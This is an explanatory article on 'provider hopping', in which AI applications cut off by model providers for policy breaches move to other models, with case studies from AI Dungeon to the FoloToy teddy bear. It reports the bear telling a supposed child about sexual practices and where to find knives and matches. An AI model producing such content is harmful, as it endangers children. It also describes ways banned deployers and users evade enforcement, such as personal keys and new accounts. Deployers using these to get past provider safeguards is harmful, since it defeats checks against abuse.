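# Provider hopping by AI applications and the limits of enforcing usage policies upstream

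## How AI applications depend on model providers, and how a provider cuts one off

Most AI applications run on a model that another company built and operates. Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models. Deployers, which range from one-person projects to large software firms, use that access to build products for end users. Each provider publishes a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may use its model for. A deployer that breaks the policy can lose its account, which leaves its application without a model to run on. The deployer may then turn to provider hopping, which means connecting the same application to another provider's model. Whether a usage policy can prevent a harmful use or only move it to another provider depends largely on how easy it is to switch.

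The provider is upstream in this chain, and the deployer and its end users are downstream. One company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, runs ChatGPT on its own models, and some deployers train their own. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to oversee AI models in use, separates the roles because the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to the public, and users write the questions. Each party can misbehave without the others' knowledge. Ansari adds a fourth role, the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on new examples, which can change its behaviour.

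### One request from a chatbot app

Suppose a small company offers a homework chatbot for phones, and a student types a question into it. The app sends the question to the company's server, which adds the earlier part of the conversation and a set of instructions that the student never sees (the system prompt). These instructions might set the bot's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The server then sends all of this text to the provider's API, the interface through which outside software reaches the model, along with a secret key that identifies the company's account. The provider checks the key, runs the text through the model, charges the account and returns an answer. The company's server may shorten the answer, filter it, turn it into speech or combine it with the output of a second model before the student receives it.

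The provider has the account holder's contact and billing details, and the system prompt, the student's question and the model's answer all pass through its machines. OpenAI's May 2025 contract for API customers allows it to use this content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

A request doesn't show the provider the finished product, including how the company advertises the app, what the screen looks like, how old the student is or what happens to the answer. Sometimes a system prompt leaves little doubt about the audience, as when it tells the model to speak to a five-year-old, but a neutral prompt gives no such clue. Contracts address this gap by making the customer responsible, since the customer can see the product. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including its end users' activity, and must cover OpenAI's costs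 if a third party brings a claim over the customer's application. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise sets extra requirements for products that serve minors, which the deployer must carry out.

Until October 2022, OpenAI's "App Review" process required developers to submit an application and wait for approval, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). OpenAI dropped the wait that month, and on 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register applications, saying it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. Since then it has mostly judged applications by their traffic rather than by looking at the product. A rule in force since 20 November 2026 again requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but it exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features, so the homework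 app would still launch without anyone at OpenAI having seen it.

End users may not know which provider an app depends on. Anthropic's policy requires consumer chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but the notice need not name Anthropic, its model Claude or any other model. OpenAI's agreement forbids either party to make public statements about the relationship without the other's written permission. A parent who finds something alarming in the homework app can complain to the app's maker, but may not know which provider could cut off the app.

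### The steps of enforcement

Providers enforce usage policies whose texts differ a good deal. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 model developers and sorted the uses they prohibited into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of these, OpenAI's 46 and Perplexity's 12. Klyman also compared the policies in pairs, counting two policies as agreeing on a category if both prohibited the use or neither did. Anthropic's policy agreed on fewer than 60% of the categories with the policy of each other developer whose models Amazon's cloud service distributed.

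Those counts date from April 2024, and the companies have since rewritten their policies, but the policies still differ. OpenAI's current policy prohibits political campaigning and real-money gambling. Anthropic's prohibits deceptive political material and voter suppression, but it has no general ban on campaigning and does not mention gambling. A campaign tool that loses its OpenAI account can therefore apply openly to a provider without such a ban, describe its business accurately, and break no rule there, so not all hopping is evasion.

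OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists its tools for detecting violations as classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Staff may review what these tools flag. OpenAI also acts on outside reports, which can reveal problems that the traffic did not, because a model provider can't see the finished product. In 2025, for example, a consumer group's findings led OpenAI to suspend the maker of the FoloToy teddy bear.

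Model providers enforce their policies on API customers by account, though the misconduct may come from one end user among thousands. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the customer's entire account. A handful of abusive users in a very large app might stay under such a threshold. If they exceed it, the deployer receives the warning, and any later cut-off affects every other user of the app. Under its agreement, OpenAI can sometimes act more narrowly by asking the customer to suspend a particular end user's account, and can suspend that account itself if the customer is slow to do so. This helps only where end users have accounts.

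A warning leaves the application running. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists prohibited content, attempts to get round safety filters, and API misuse such as spam, phishing or sharing keys as common triggers, and advises customers to adjust their use. OpenAI's grounds for deactivating an account include repeated violations after a warning, serious breaches of policy, suspected break-ins and failure to complete an identity check. Anthropic's policy also allows intermediate steps, such as throttling (slowing down) an account or limiting what it can do.

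The contracts let providers suspend a customer faster than they can terminate the agreement. To terminate for a breach, OpenAI must give written notice and allow the customer thirty days to fix it. It may suspend a customer that violates the agreement or its policies after making reasonable efforts to give notice, or without notice where necessary. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly require thirty days' notice for termination in most cases, but allow suspension as soon as Anthropic reasonably believes that the customer, or any of its users, is breaking the usage policy. In practice, then, a provider takes an application offline quickly by suspending the customer, and termination may follow. Anthropic accepts no liability for the deployer's losses from a suspension, and its terms separately exclude the cost of buying a substitute service, so the deployer bears the cost of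 switching providers.

Both companies hear appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. There were between three and four appeals for every hundred bans, and about one appeal in ten succeeded. The January edition listed 1.45 million bans for the preceding half-year, so the total rose nearly eightfold.

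None of this shows how many applications lost access to their model. Anthropic's totals combine consumer and API accounts, so a ban on a student's chatbot subscription counts the same as a ban on a deployer with a million users. Even less information was public when Klyman surveyed it. Of 14 developers that had supplied material for published transparency reports, 10 disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement, 8 said whether users could appeal and 7 said whether they gave reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on generative AI.

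### Open-weight models: a policy without a switch

An open-weight model's trained parameters can be downloaded by anyone. A deployer that runs such a model on its own hardware needs no account or key from the developer and sends the developer no traffic, so the developer cannot use most of the steps above to cut it off. If a usage policy applies at all, it applies as a term in the licence that comes with the download.

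Klyman found practical and legal obstacles to enforcing such a term. A developer has few ways of seeing what people do with a model that they run themselves or that another company hosts for them. These licences are also copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters. If it does not, a person who ignores the restrictions may have infringed nothing. Klyman also reports an argument that the restrictions would be weak even if copyright applied, because a licensee who passes the model on has no duty to enforce them against the recipients, and the original developer cannot sue those recipients itself. Finally, the restrictions may not extend to separate software that takes its input from the model.

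Open developers' policies nevertheless prohibit slightly more categories on average than closed developers' policies, 24.5 against 20. Klyman offers several explanations. One is that open developers reuse standard licences with long lists of restrictions. Another is that a developer that cannot enforce its policy against individual users loses little by adding restrictions.

Klyman thinks the licences have some effect, because companies will probably comply to avoid legal risk and most users do not want to generate prohibited content anyway. This is plausible for ordinary licensees, but less plausible for a deployer that needs a new model because it has just lost an account for breaking a provider's rules. Such a deployer may not even need to break a licence. Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B and xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use.

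A deployer can also rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can cut the deployer off by closing its account. But the host has its own policy, which may not match the developer's, and it would have to build separate enforcement for each model it carries. Klyman found little evidence that such intermediaries had done so.

Ansari's later, more technical survey supports the same conclusion. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. But those fifteen are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse. Controls on a platform's own servers can survive fine-tuning, but they do not apply to a deployer who hosts the model independently.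 Ansari treats local use as a limit on the coverage of the whole scheme.

### Where a cut-off application can go, and what the move costs

The simplest option for a deployer that has lost its access is to open an account with a rival provider. It can also download an open-weight model, rent one from a host, or use an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one account and one interface. The provider may then see the aggregator as its customer and know little about the deployer, which helps explain why OpenAI now wants to approve such intermediaries in advance.

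A deployer's remaining options are to return to the same provider by opening a new account under another name, or to buy access to it from a reseller, authorised or not. Anthropic's policy forbids a banned person from returning through a new or existing account, forbids anyone else from giving them access, and prohibits unauthorised resale. OpenAI's agreement bars customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. To enforce these terms against a returning customer, the provider must first recognise them, which is the hard part.

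Some applications let end users supply their own API keys, so each user is a direct customer of the provider and the deployer doesn't need its own account.

Connecting an application to a new provider is usually the easy part of switching. Many providers, and the common programs for running open-weight models, accept requests in the format that OpenAI's API uses. A developer whose code already uses that format changes the address the server sends requests to, the API key and the model name. For a simple chatbot, this can take as little as an afternoon.

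An application's prompts and fine-tuning are harder to move than its connection to the provider. Developers adjust prompts to one model's habits, and wording that keeps that model polite and on topic may make another curt or evasive, so somebody has to test and rewrite the prompts. Fine-tuning is harder still to replace, because a closed model fine-tuned through a provider's service stays with the provider, and the deployer has to repeat the training elsewhere. The deployer may own its old application's transcripts, but OpenAI's policy forbids using its models' outputs, including those from ordinary product use, to train a substitute for them. This deprives only deployers that respect contracts of a convenient source of training data. A rival provider may charge more or less per request, and a deployer that runs a model itself pays for hardware even when nobody is using the app.

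OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying models directly to the coding tool Cursor. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Cursor already offered its own models alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that users could switch between them. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at roughly 5%. Truell had reason to play down the damage, and Cursor is much larger than most deployers, so the figure is weak evidence about the market as a whole. But it does show that one of the best-known AI applications had spread its traffic widely enough to survive losing a leading provider.

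Users who still wanted OpenAI's models in Cursor could enter their own API keys, but they couldn't use several features that depended on access through Cursor itself, including automatic model selection and cloud-based agents. Popular AI says that developers can easily move files they hold themselves (source code, tests, written instructions for the model), but not memory or automation stored inside one company's platform. It adds that a similar cutoff could do much more harm to a smaller product.

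Quality matters most in a move to open weights. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are some months behind the best closed ones, which is a real loss for a coding tool whose customers want the strongest model available. But a companion chatbot or talking toy that satisfied its users on last year's closed model can probably do so on this year's open one. Ansari also notes that small, efficient models on consumer hardware can now do things that previously required large data centres. The applications that can most easily leave the providers' reach are therefore those that don't need the strongest models, and these can still be harmful.

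### A simple model of displacement

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much harm a cut-off prevents if the application comes back.

Take a period of T days that begins when the provider cuts the application off. Before the cut-off, the application did one unit of harmful activity a day and each unit caused one unit of harm, so left alone it would have caused T units over the period. Instead it is offline for d days and causes none. It then returns on another model with a share s of its former activity, and each unit of that activity causes r times as much harm as before. The harm over the period is now s × r × (T − d). Dividing by T and subtracting from one gives

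$$\text{fraction of harm averted} = 1 - s \cdot r \cdot \left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

The share s is the displacement, meaning the part of the banned activity that continues elsewhere. The factor r represents the difference between the models. It is below one if the new model refuses more or the deployer has improved its conduct, and above one if the new model has weaker safeguards.

Suppose the application is offline for a week (d = 7) in a year (T = 365) and returns with 90% of its activity (s = 0.9). If the new model is as harmful as the old one (r = 1), the cut-off prevents about 12% of the year's harm. Ten of those 12 percentage points come from users who never returned, and the rest come from the week offline. If the new model is half as harmful (r = 0.5), the cut-off prevents about 56%. If the new model is 50% more harmful (r = 1.5), the cut-off increases the year's harm by about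 32%.

The result depends much more on r than on the length of the outage. With r = 1, keeping the application offline for ninety days instead of seven raises the harm averted from 12% to about 32%, still well below what a safer replacement model achieves after a one-week outage. With the original values of s, d and T, a replacement only about 13% more harmful per unit cancels the benefit. A provider with strict safeguards can easily increase total harm by pushing a deployer towards a laxer supplier, although it will no longer supply the model itself.

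The formula assumes a single cut-off, but the next provider may cut the application off too. It doesn't account for end users who leave for a different application with the same fault, which lowers s without lowering the harm. It also omits the value of the legitimate uses that stop along with the banned one, and any changes a deployer makes to win its old account back.

The formula's largest omission is deterrence. Other deployers may see the cut-off and abandon a similar use, or never start one, and the formula doesn't count the harm this prevents. When r = 1, a cut-off averts about an eighth of one application's yearly harm. If one cut-off in eight led a single comparable deployer to give up the banned use for a year, deterrence would avert about as much harm as the direct effect.

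## Early cases: AI Dungeon, Project December, JanitorAI, Chub and Civitai

OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, then its most capable language model, in 2020. By September 2021 it had clashed with two of its best-known customers over what their users did with the model. More disputes followed in 2023, when deployers had better alternatives. All of these disputes involved sexual content.

### AI Dungeon

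AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched it in December 2019 on an OpenAI model that anyone could download, and added the newer GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but made an exception for Latitude. Many players used that freedom to write erotica. One player, who had found a security flaw in the game, searched 188,000 adventures from April 2021 and found words suggesting explicit content in 31% of them.

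OpenAI objected to some AI Dungeon stories that depicted the sexual abuse of children. The two companies disagree about how the dispute began. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had uncovered the stories in April and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 help page, says that Latitude learned of the stories itself and approached OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models. By Latitude's account, OpenAI then changed its content policy to ban such material and told Latitude to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's. Latitude agreed with the ban, but OpenAI's filter also blocked adult sex and fantasy violence, which are common in adventure games. Latitude writes that "The risk of getting shut down was real," so it rushed out its own filter.

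The filter went live on 26 April 2021, but Latitude did not tell players until the next day. It flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and Latitude planned to have staff read flagged private stories. Players cancelled subscriptions and left angry reviews. Utah Business reported three weeks later that the game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6.

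Some of the bans that followed unfairly punished players for forbidden scenes they had not asked for, a problem neither company had foreseen. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text it had not screened properly, so the model sometimes produced such scenes unprompted. Latitude removed the bad text and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. In August 2021, Latitude stopped human review of players' stories.

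OpenAI restricted Latitude but never terminated its access. The game stayed online, and the threat of a shutdown was enough to change the product within weeks. Some players switched to other models before Latitude did. NovelAI, a new rival, was built on GPT-Neo, an open-weight model outside OpenAI's control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's chat server grew from zero to over 6,000 members in a few days, before the product had reached its first test version. That was equal to almost a third of AI Dungeon's daily audience, which OpenAI's website put at more than 20,000 players. But joining a chat server is free, and many of the 6,000 probably kept playing AI Dungeon. Other players ran open-weight models on their own computers with free programs such as KoboldAI, where no company could read or filter their stories.

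Latitude itself took longer to switch providers. It approached AI21 Labs, an Israeli model provider, soon after AI21 launched its Jurassic-1 models in August 2021, and tested a prototype before moving the game across. The switch therefore began at least three months after the filter, and Latitude could prepare it while the game still ran on OpenAI's model. In AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), Latitude's head of product, Ryan Seamons, says the company wanted a supplier that understood fiction. AI21 gives two reasons for the switch, the cost of running OpenAI's model and OpenAI's restrictions on violence, since quests need swords and fights. The document is AI21's own advertising and does not mention the stories about children.

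Latitude began with AI21's largest model, which had 178 billion parameters, but found that AI Dungeon did not need one that large. It switched to a 17-billion-parameter model that was cheaper and responded faster. So AI Dungeon could leave a leading provider without needing an equally large model elsewhere.

AI Dungeon ended up looser in some respects than OpenAI had wanted, but Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving minors, the issue that started the dispute, and kept filters to enforce it. It stopped human moderation of unpublished stories, encrypted them, and redesigned its software so that the game no longer depended on any single model provider. According to AI Dungeon's *AI Versions and Updates*, it added two open-weight models in December 2023, Mixtral and MythoMax, the second a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted for storytelling.

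OpenAI's models also returned to AI Dungeon. The change log in Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* lists an experimental launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 20 February 2024, less than three years after the dispute. At one point Latitude made ChatGPT the default for new subscribers in place of the AI21 model, according to AI Dungeon's *Product Updates*. Latitude was by then an OpenAI customer again, but it could move its players to another model if the two companies had another dispute.

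### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built a chatbot called Samantha in 2020 and put it on a website, Project December, where visitors could also design their own chatbots. He first accessed GPT-3 through a borrowed beta-testing credential. The site drew little attention until July 2021, when the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that a man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée.

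Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to handle the new visitors. Within days of the article, OpenAI raised concerns that visitors could train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). OpenAI wanted limits on the project, including an automated tool to monitor conversations, but Rohrer refused. He thought conversations with a chatbot were the most private kind because no other person takes part, and that adults could decide for themselves what to discuss with one. On 1 September 2021, he posted that OpenAI had emailed him Samantha's "death sentence".

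The sources are vague about what replaced GPT-3. Futurism writes that the cut-off left Samantha running on weaker and less convincing text models, but doesn't name them. The replacement was most likely GPT-2, the downloadable predecessor of GPT-3. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* reports that both applications already used GPT-2 alongside GPT-3. If so, Rohrer did not have to switch providers, because he could fall back on a model that he already had and that OpenAI could not withdraw.

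Rohrer was not satisfied with the fallback and soon shut Samantha down. The illusion of a warm, attentive companion depended on how well the model wrote, and an independent developer in 2021 had few ways to match GPT-3. Latitude found another large model within months, but it was a funded company that could offer a supplier thousands of daily players. Project December survived, and Rohrer later used the site to sell conversations with simulations of dead people.

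On 11 September, Rohrer also accused OpenAI of searching all customers' prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched (reproduced in Gadgets 360, 2021). He gave no proof, and such a crude search would have caught many innocent customers. But providers see every prompt, so they could look for a banned application by its characteristic text instead of by account name. A developer who knew about a search for the chatbot's name could evade it by renaming the chatbot.

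### JanitorAI and the users who brought their own keys

JanitorAI is a website where people role-play with chatbot characters written by other users. It opened on 1 June 2023 and reached a million users in 17 days, largely because it allowed sexual conversations. Most of its early conversations ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade "erotic chat" and content meant to arouse sexual excitement, and in July the company sent JanitorAI's owners a cease-and-desist letter.

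JanitorAI's founder, Jan Zoltkowski, later wrote in an opinion piece for The Information that his website had lost its connection to OpenAI's API and that OpenAI had disabled some of his users' accounts. JanitorAI kept operating, and in September Zoltkowski told Semafor that it had about 3 million users (*The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends*, 2023). Some users complained online that they had lost their companions, while others were still chatting through their own OpenAI developer accounts.

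This arrangement, now common, is called "bring your own key". Each user copies a personal key into the application's settings, and the application attaches it to that user's requests. The provider then has thousands of small customers' keys to disable instead of one, and closing an account cuts off only one person.

To block a whole application, a provider has to find something that requests from the application's users have in common. Requests that pass through the deployer's server share a network address, which the provider can block, but requests sent directly from users' browsers come from thousands of addresses. The provider can also search for wording that the application adds to every prompt, but on a site like JanitorAI, users write most of the character descriptions. The provider can send the deployer a legal letter, though the deployer may never have signed the provider's contract.

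Although the arrangement makes the application harder to stop, it helps the provider catch individual abusive users, because their requests are no longer mixed in with other users' requests in a deployer's large account. A person who uses a personal key only for erotic role-play has an account full of violations, which an automated system can easily detect, and the provider can close that account without affecting the application's other users.

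A banned user can still easily open another account. One woman told Semafor that OpenAI had already banned her once, and that if it happened again she planned to register with a phone number bought online for less than a dollar. Her main expense was the model itself, which cost up to 12 cents for 750 words of output. A casual user might well give up because of that price or the instructions for obtaining a key, which Semafor describes as sometimes complicated, but a ban added almost nothing to a committed user's costs.

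It is unclear whether OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries covers a site like JanitorAI. A user who enters an API key and picks a model is close to using that model directly, but the site also adds characters and a community, which might bring it under the rule's exemption for applications with features of their own.

Zoltkowski's longer-term response to the letter was to build a model to match OpenAI's GPT-4. He trained an open-source model on conversations from JanitorAI, choosing the best exchanges by hand. Some of those exchanges presumably contained output from OpenAI's models, since the site had largely run on them. In September, two months after the letter, he was still working on the model and looking for investors, so in the meantime users with their own keys kept part of the service running.

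JanitorAI kept some limits. Users told Semafor that it banned hate speech and content involving minors, and one praised its active moderation. Reporters tested the site a few months later, and in January 2024 *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) listed it among several sites on which users could easily engage in sexual role-play involving children.

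### Chub and the arrival of Llama

Weiss and Sternlicht's article was mainly about Chub, short for Character Hub. Its founder, who goes by Lore, started it because Character.AI, a popular chatbot service, had cracked down on sexual conversations. From March 2023, Chub was a catalogue of characters that people could upload and try. In July it added its own chat service, built on Meta's Llama 2, with fees starting at $5 a month. By January, Lore put its revenue at more than $1 million a year.

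There is no record of a provider closing an account belonging to Chub. The site matters as a destination for people other companies had turned away. Its homepage advertised to them with the line "Banned from OpenAI?" and an offer of "uncensored alternatives". Its rules were also far weaker than those of the services it replaced. Weiss and Sternlicht found more than 500 scenarios on the site that sexualised children, and the founder said he did not moderate users' text prompts. He claimed to moderate the accompanying pictures heavily, but the reporters often found sexually explicit ones.

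Before Meta's models appeared, small companies in this market mostly built on OpenAI's. They "were playing Whac-a-Mole with OpenAI", said Connor Cone, the technology chief of the chatbot company MyPeach.ai. Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, and it leaked within weeks. Llama 2 followed that summer with a licence that allowed commercial use. Developers could now download a capable model and charge for access to it without a supplier monitoring the traffic.

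The founders of eight such services, including JanitorAI and Chub, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models. This is the best evidence from the period that a class of applications moved to open weights, but it does not show that bans caused the move. The creator of Allie, a chatbot among the eight, also mentioned Llama's sophistication and the number of developers working with it, and Chub's founder stressed the right to use it commercially. A developer with no complaint about OpenAI might have chosen Llama for those reasons alone.

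Meta's terms for Llama 2 prohibited child exploitation, though such a licence is hard to enforce. A spokesperson said Meta could revoke a developer's licence and report offenders to the police, but gave no example of the company acting against anyone.

### Civitai and OctoML

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, most of them modified versions of open-weight ones. Users can also generate images on the site. In 2023 another company, OctoML, ran the models for this service on servers rented from Amazon. OctoML could stop running the models, even though their developers could not withdraw them.

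On 5 December 2023 the news site 404 Media published an investigation into Civitai. Staff at OctoML, Civitai's cloud computing provider, had worried in internal messages that the company was producing images which "could be categorized as child pornography", and the reporters had also seen prompts for sexual images of real people. OctoML first indicated that it would keep Civitai as a customer under new safeguards, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. It installed a filter that blocked sexually explicit images, but by 9 December it had decided to end the relationship.

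Civitai responded by directing its users' anger at OctoML, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The site labelled each rejected picture "Blocked by OctoML" and linked to OctoML's contact form. On a page explaining the filter, Civitai said it was looking for another supplier. On the Saturday morning, it updated the page to say that it had found a potential one and that explicit images might return as early as the next day. Civitai was still selling image generation in May 2025, when it lost its card processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

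Civitai found a substitute quickly because OctoML had supplied only computing power. Civitai and its users already had the models, so a new host could run the same ones, and nobody had to rewrite prompts or get used to a different image style. Civitai expected to finish switching in days, whereas Latitude had needed months.

Civitai also tightened its own rules that week. On the day of the investigation, it introduced a modification that steered its models away from depicting children and was applied automatically to prompts with mature themes. By that evening, it had applied the modification to more than 1.4 million images. It also began to block prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media found that this filter stopped nude pictures of Taylor Swift but let through pictures of other famous women.

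Civitai introduced the first of these safeguards before OctoML ended the relationship, probably more because of press coverage than because of the cut-off. Unlike OctoML's filter, the safeguard belonged to Civitai, so it could stay in place under a new supplier. A deployer that switches providers can therefore be somewhat safer at its next provider, even if that provider has looser requirements.

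### Where the moves led

Several of these disputes pushed people towards models with fewer restrictions. NovelAI and the self-hosted programs attracted players who objected to AI Dungeon's filter. JanitorAI's founder turned to a model he could train for erotic conversation, and Chub recruited people whom OpenAI had banned. The harm per unit of activity (r in the previous section's formula) probably rose for those who ended up on Chub, because OpenAI tried to detect sexual content involving children and Chub did not moderate prompts for it.

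AI Dungeon and Civitai fit that description less neatly. Latitude moved to a provider that was more relaxed about violence but kept the rule OpenAI had cared about most. Civitai looked for a more tolerant host while adding safeguards against sexual images of children. Both companies had a public name and a large audience, and Civitai had raised $5.1 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chub's founder, by contrast, used a pseudonym. How much a deployer has to lose may therefore predict its conduct after a cut-off better than the new supplier's rules do.

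These cases also came to light through reporters, who notice applications with many users or a striking story. A small developer who quietly dropped an erotic chatbot after a warning from OpenAI in 2022 would have gone unreported. The cases show that determined deployers could find another model, but they provide little evidence of how many tried.

Switching models became easier between 2021 and 2023. When OpenAI cut off Rohrer, the weaker models available to him spoiled his product. Two years later, Chub could build a profitable service on a model it could download for free. In September 2023, Semafor's reporter predicted that open models would fill the gap wherever large companies refused to serve a market. Chub's paid service had already been running for about two months.

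### How the rules on adult content changed

JanitorAI lost its access for allowing something that OpenAI no longer prohibits outright. Zoltkowski writes that the ban "quietly disappeared" a few months after the letter. He may mean the block on his website rather than the written rule, and OpenAI's changelog does not make this clear. It lists a rewrite in January 2024, six months after the letter, but describes it only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

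Later changes are better documented. In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts. The company described this as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults from December.

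OpenAI postponed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers had trouble getting models to write explicit material without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

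Deployers are in a different position in late 2026. OpenAI's usage policy, in force since 20 November, contains no general ban on sexual content for adults. It prohibits sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, and exposing minors to sexual material. A site for adult role-play could therefore comply with the written policy if it kept minors out. However, OpenAI's models might still refuse some requests, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people or its service.

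OpenAI has not relaxed the rule that led to its dispute with Latitude. Its policy prohibits any sexualisation of minors, including sexual role-play and AI-generated material, and the company reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Chub's worst scenarios would have broken the policy in 2023 and would still break it in 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX and operating as SpaceXSI, went much further than OpenAI in serving demand for adult content. In July 2025 it released an image and video generator for its chatbot Grok with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. Grok also offered companion characters for erotic role-play. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for families, found in a January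 assessment that even companions built for teenagers could slip into explicit content during long conversations. Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026) cites a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

xAI then had to tighten part of what it had loosened. Users had been producing sexualised images of real women and of minors, and in January 2026, after an international outcry, the company blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as described in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Its acceptable use policy of August 2026 applies to developers as well as consumers. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons". Fictional adults are another matter. Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body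 nudity of imaginary adults, and the company's terms warned users that it might generate "sexual situations", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Even after the new rules, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). They allege that xAI built the spicy mode to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

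None of the companies, including OpenAI, has said that it relaxed its rules because banned applications had shown how easily they could switch providers. Altman said the principle was to "treat adult users like adults", and the investors who opposed adult mode knew that smaller companies already served the market and still preferred to leave it to them. The later changes do affect how to judge OpenAI's decision to cut off JanitorAI in July 2023. If OpenAI now accepts erotic conversation between an adult and a chatbot, then most of what it stopped was activity it would now allow, and the cut-off prevented harm only where the activity involved minors or real people without their consent.

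## The FoloToy teddy bear: suspended by OpenAI and soon back on sale

In November 2025 OpenAI cut off another deployer over sexual conversations, this time the maker of a toy for young children. The Singapore company FoloToy sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma, which talks with children using a language model on a remote server. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could choose another through a web portal, including one from the French company Mistral.

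Researchers tested four toys with built-in chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the fortieth annual report on dangerous toys from the consumer group U.S. PIRG (Public Interest Research Group) Education Fund. The bear, Kumma, did worst. Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught*, in Futurism, describes how its faults differed by model. On GPT-4o, the bear gave tips for "being a good kisser". With simple but persistent prompting, it also explained bondage and teacher-student role-play, then asked the supposed child which would be the most fun to explore. On Mistral's model, it explained where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches.

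The researchers had raised the subject of "kink" themselves, and PIRG later acknowledged that a child may be unlikely to use the word. But the bear also brought up sexual topics the researchers had not asked about, in conversations that lasted up to an hour.

### Ten days in November

PIRG published its report on 13 November. The next day, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism reported that the company then stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit.

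On 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review". It said it had strengthened its content moderation and added new safety rules through its cloud system. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Futurism that a week seemed short, but that what mattered was whether the toys now performed better.

OpenAI's suspension alone could not have fixed the bear's faults, because it did not affect Mistral's model, which had given the advice about knives and matches. Owners could already select that model, so FoloToy had in effect prepared for provider hopping before any provider cut it off. Halting sales did not affect the bears that families already owned, and it is unclear whether those bears stopped talking, switched to another model or kept working as before.

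### What powered the bear after its return

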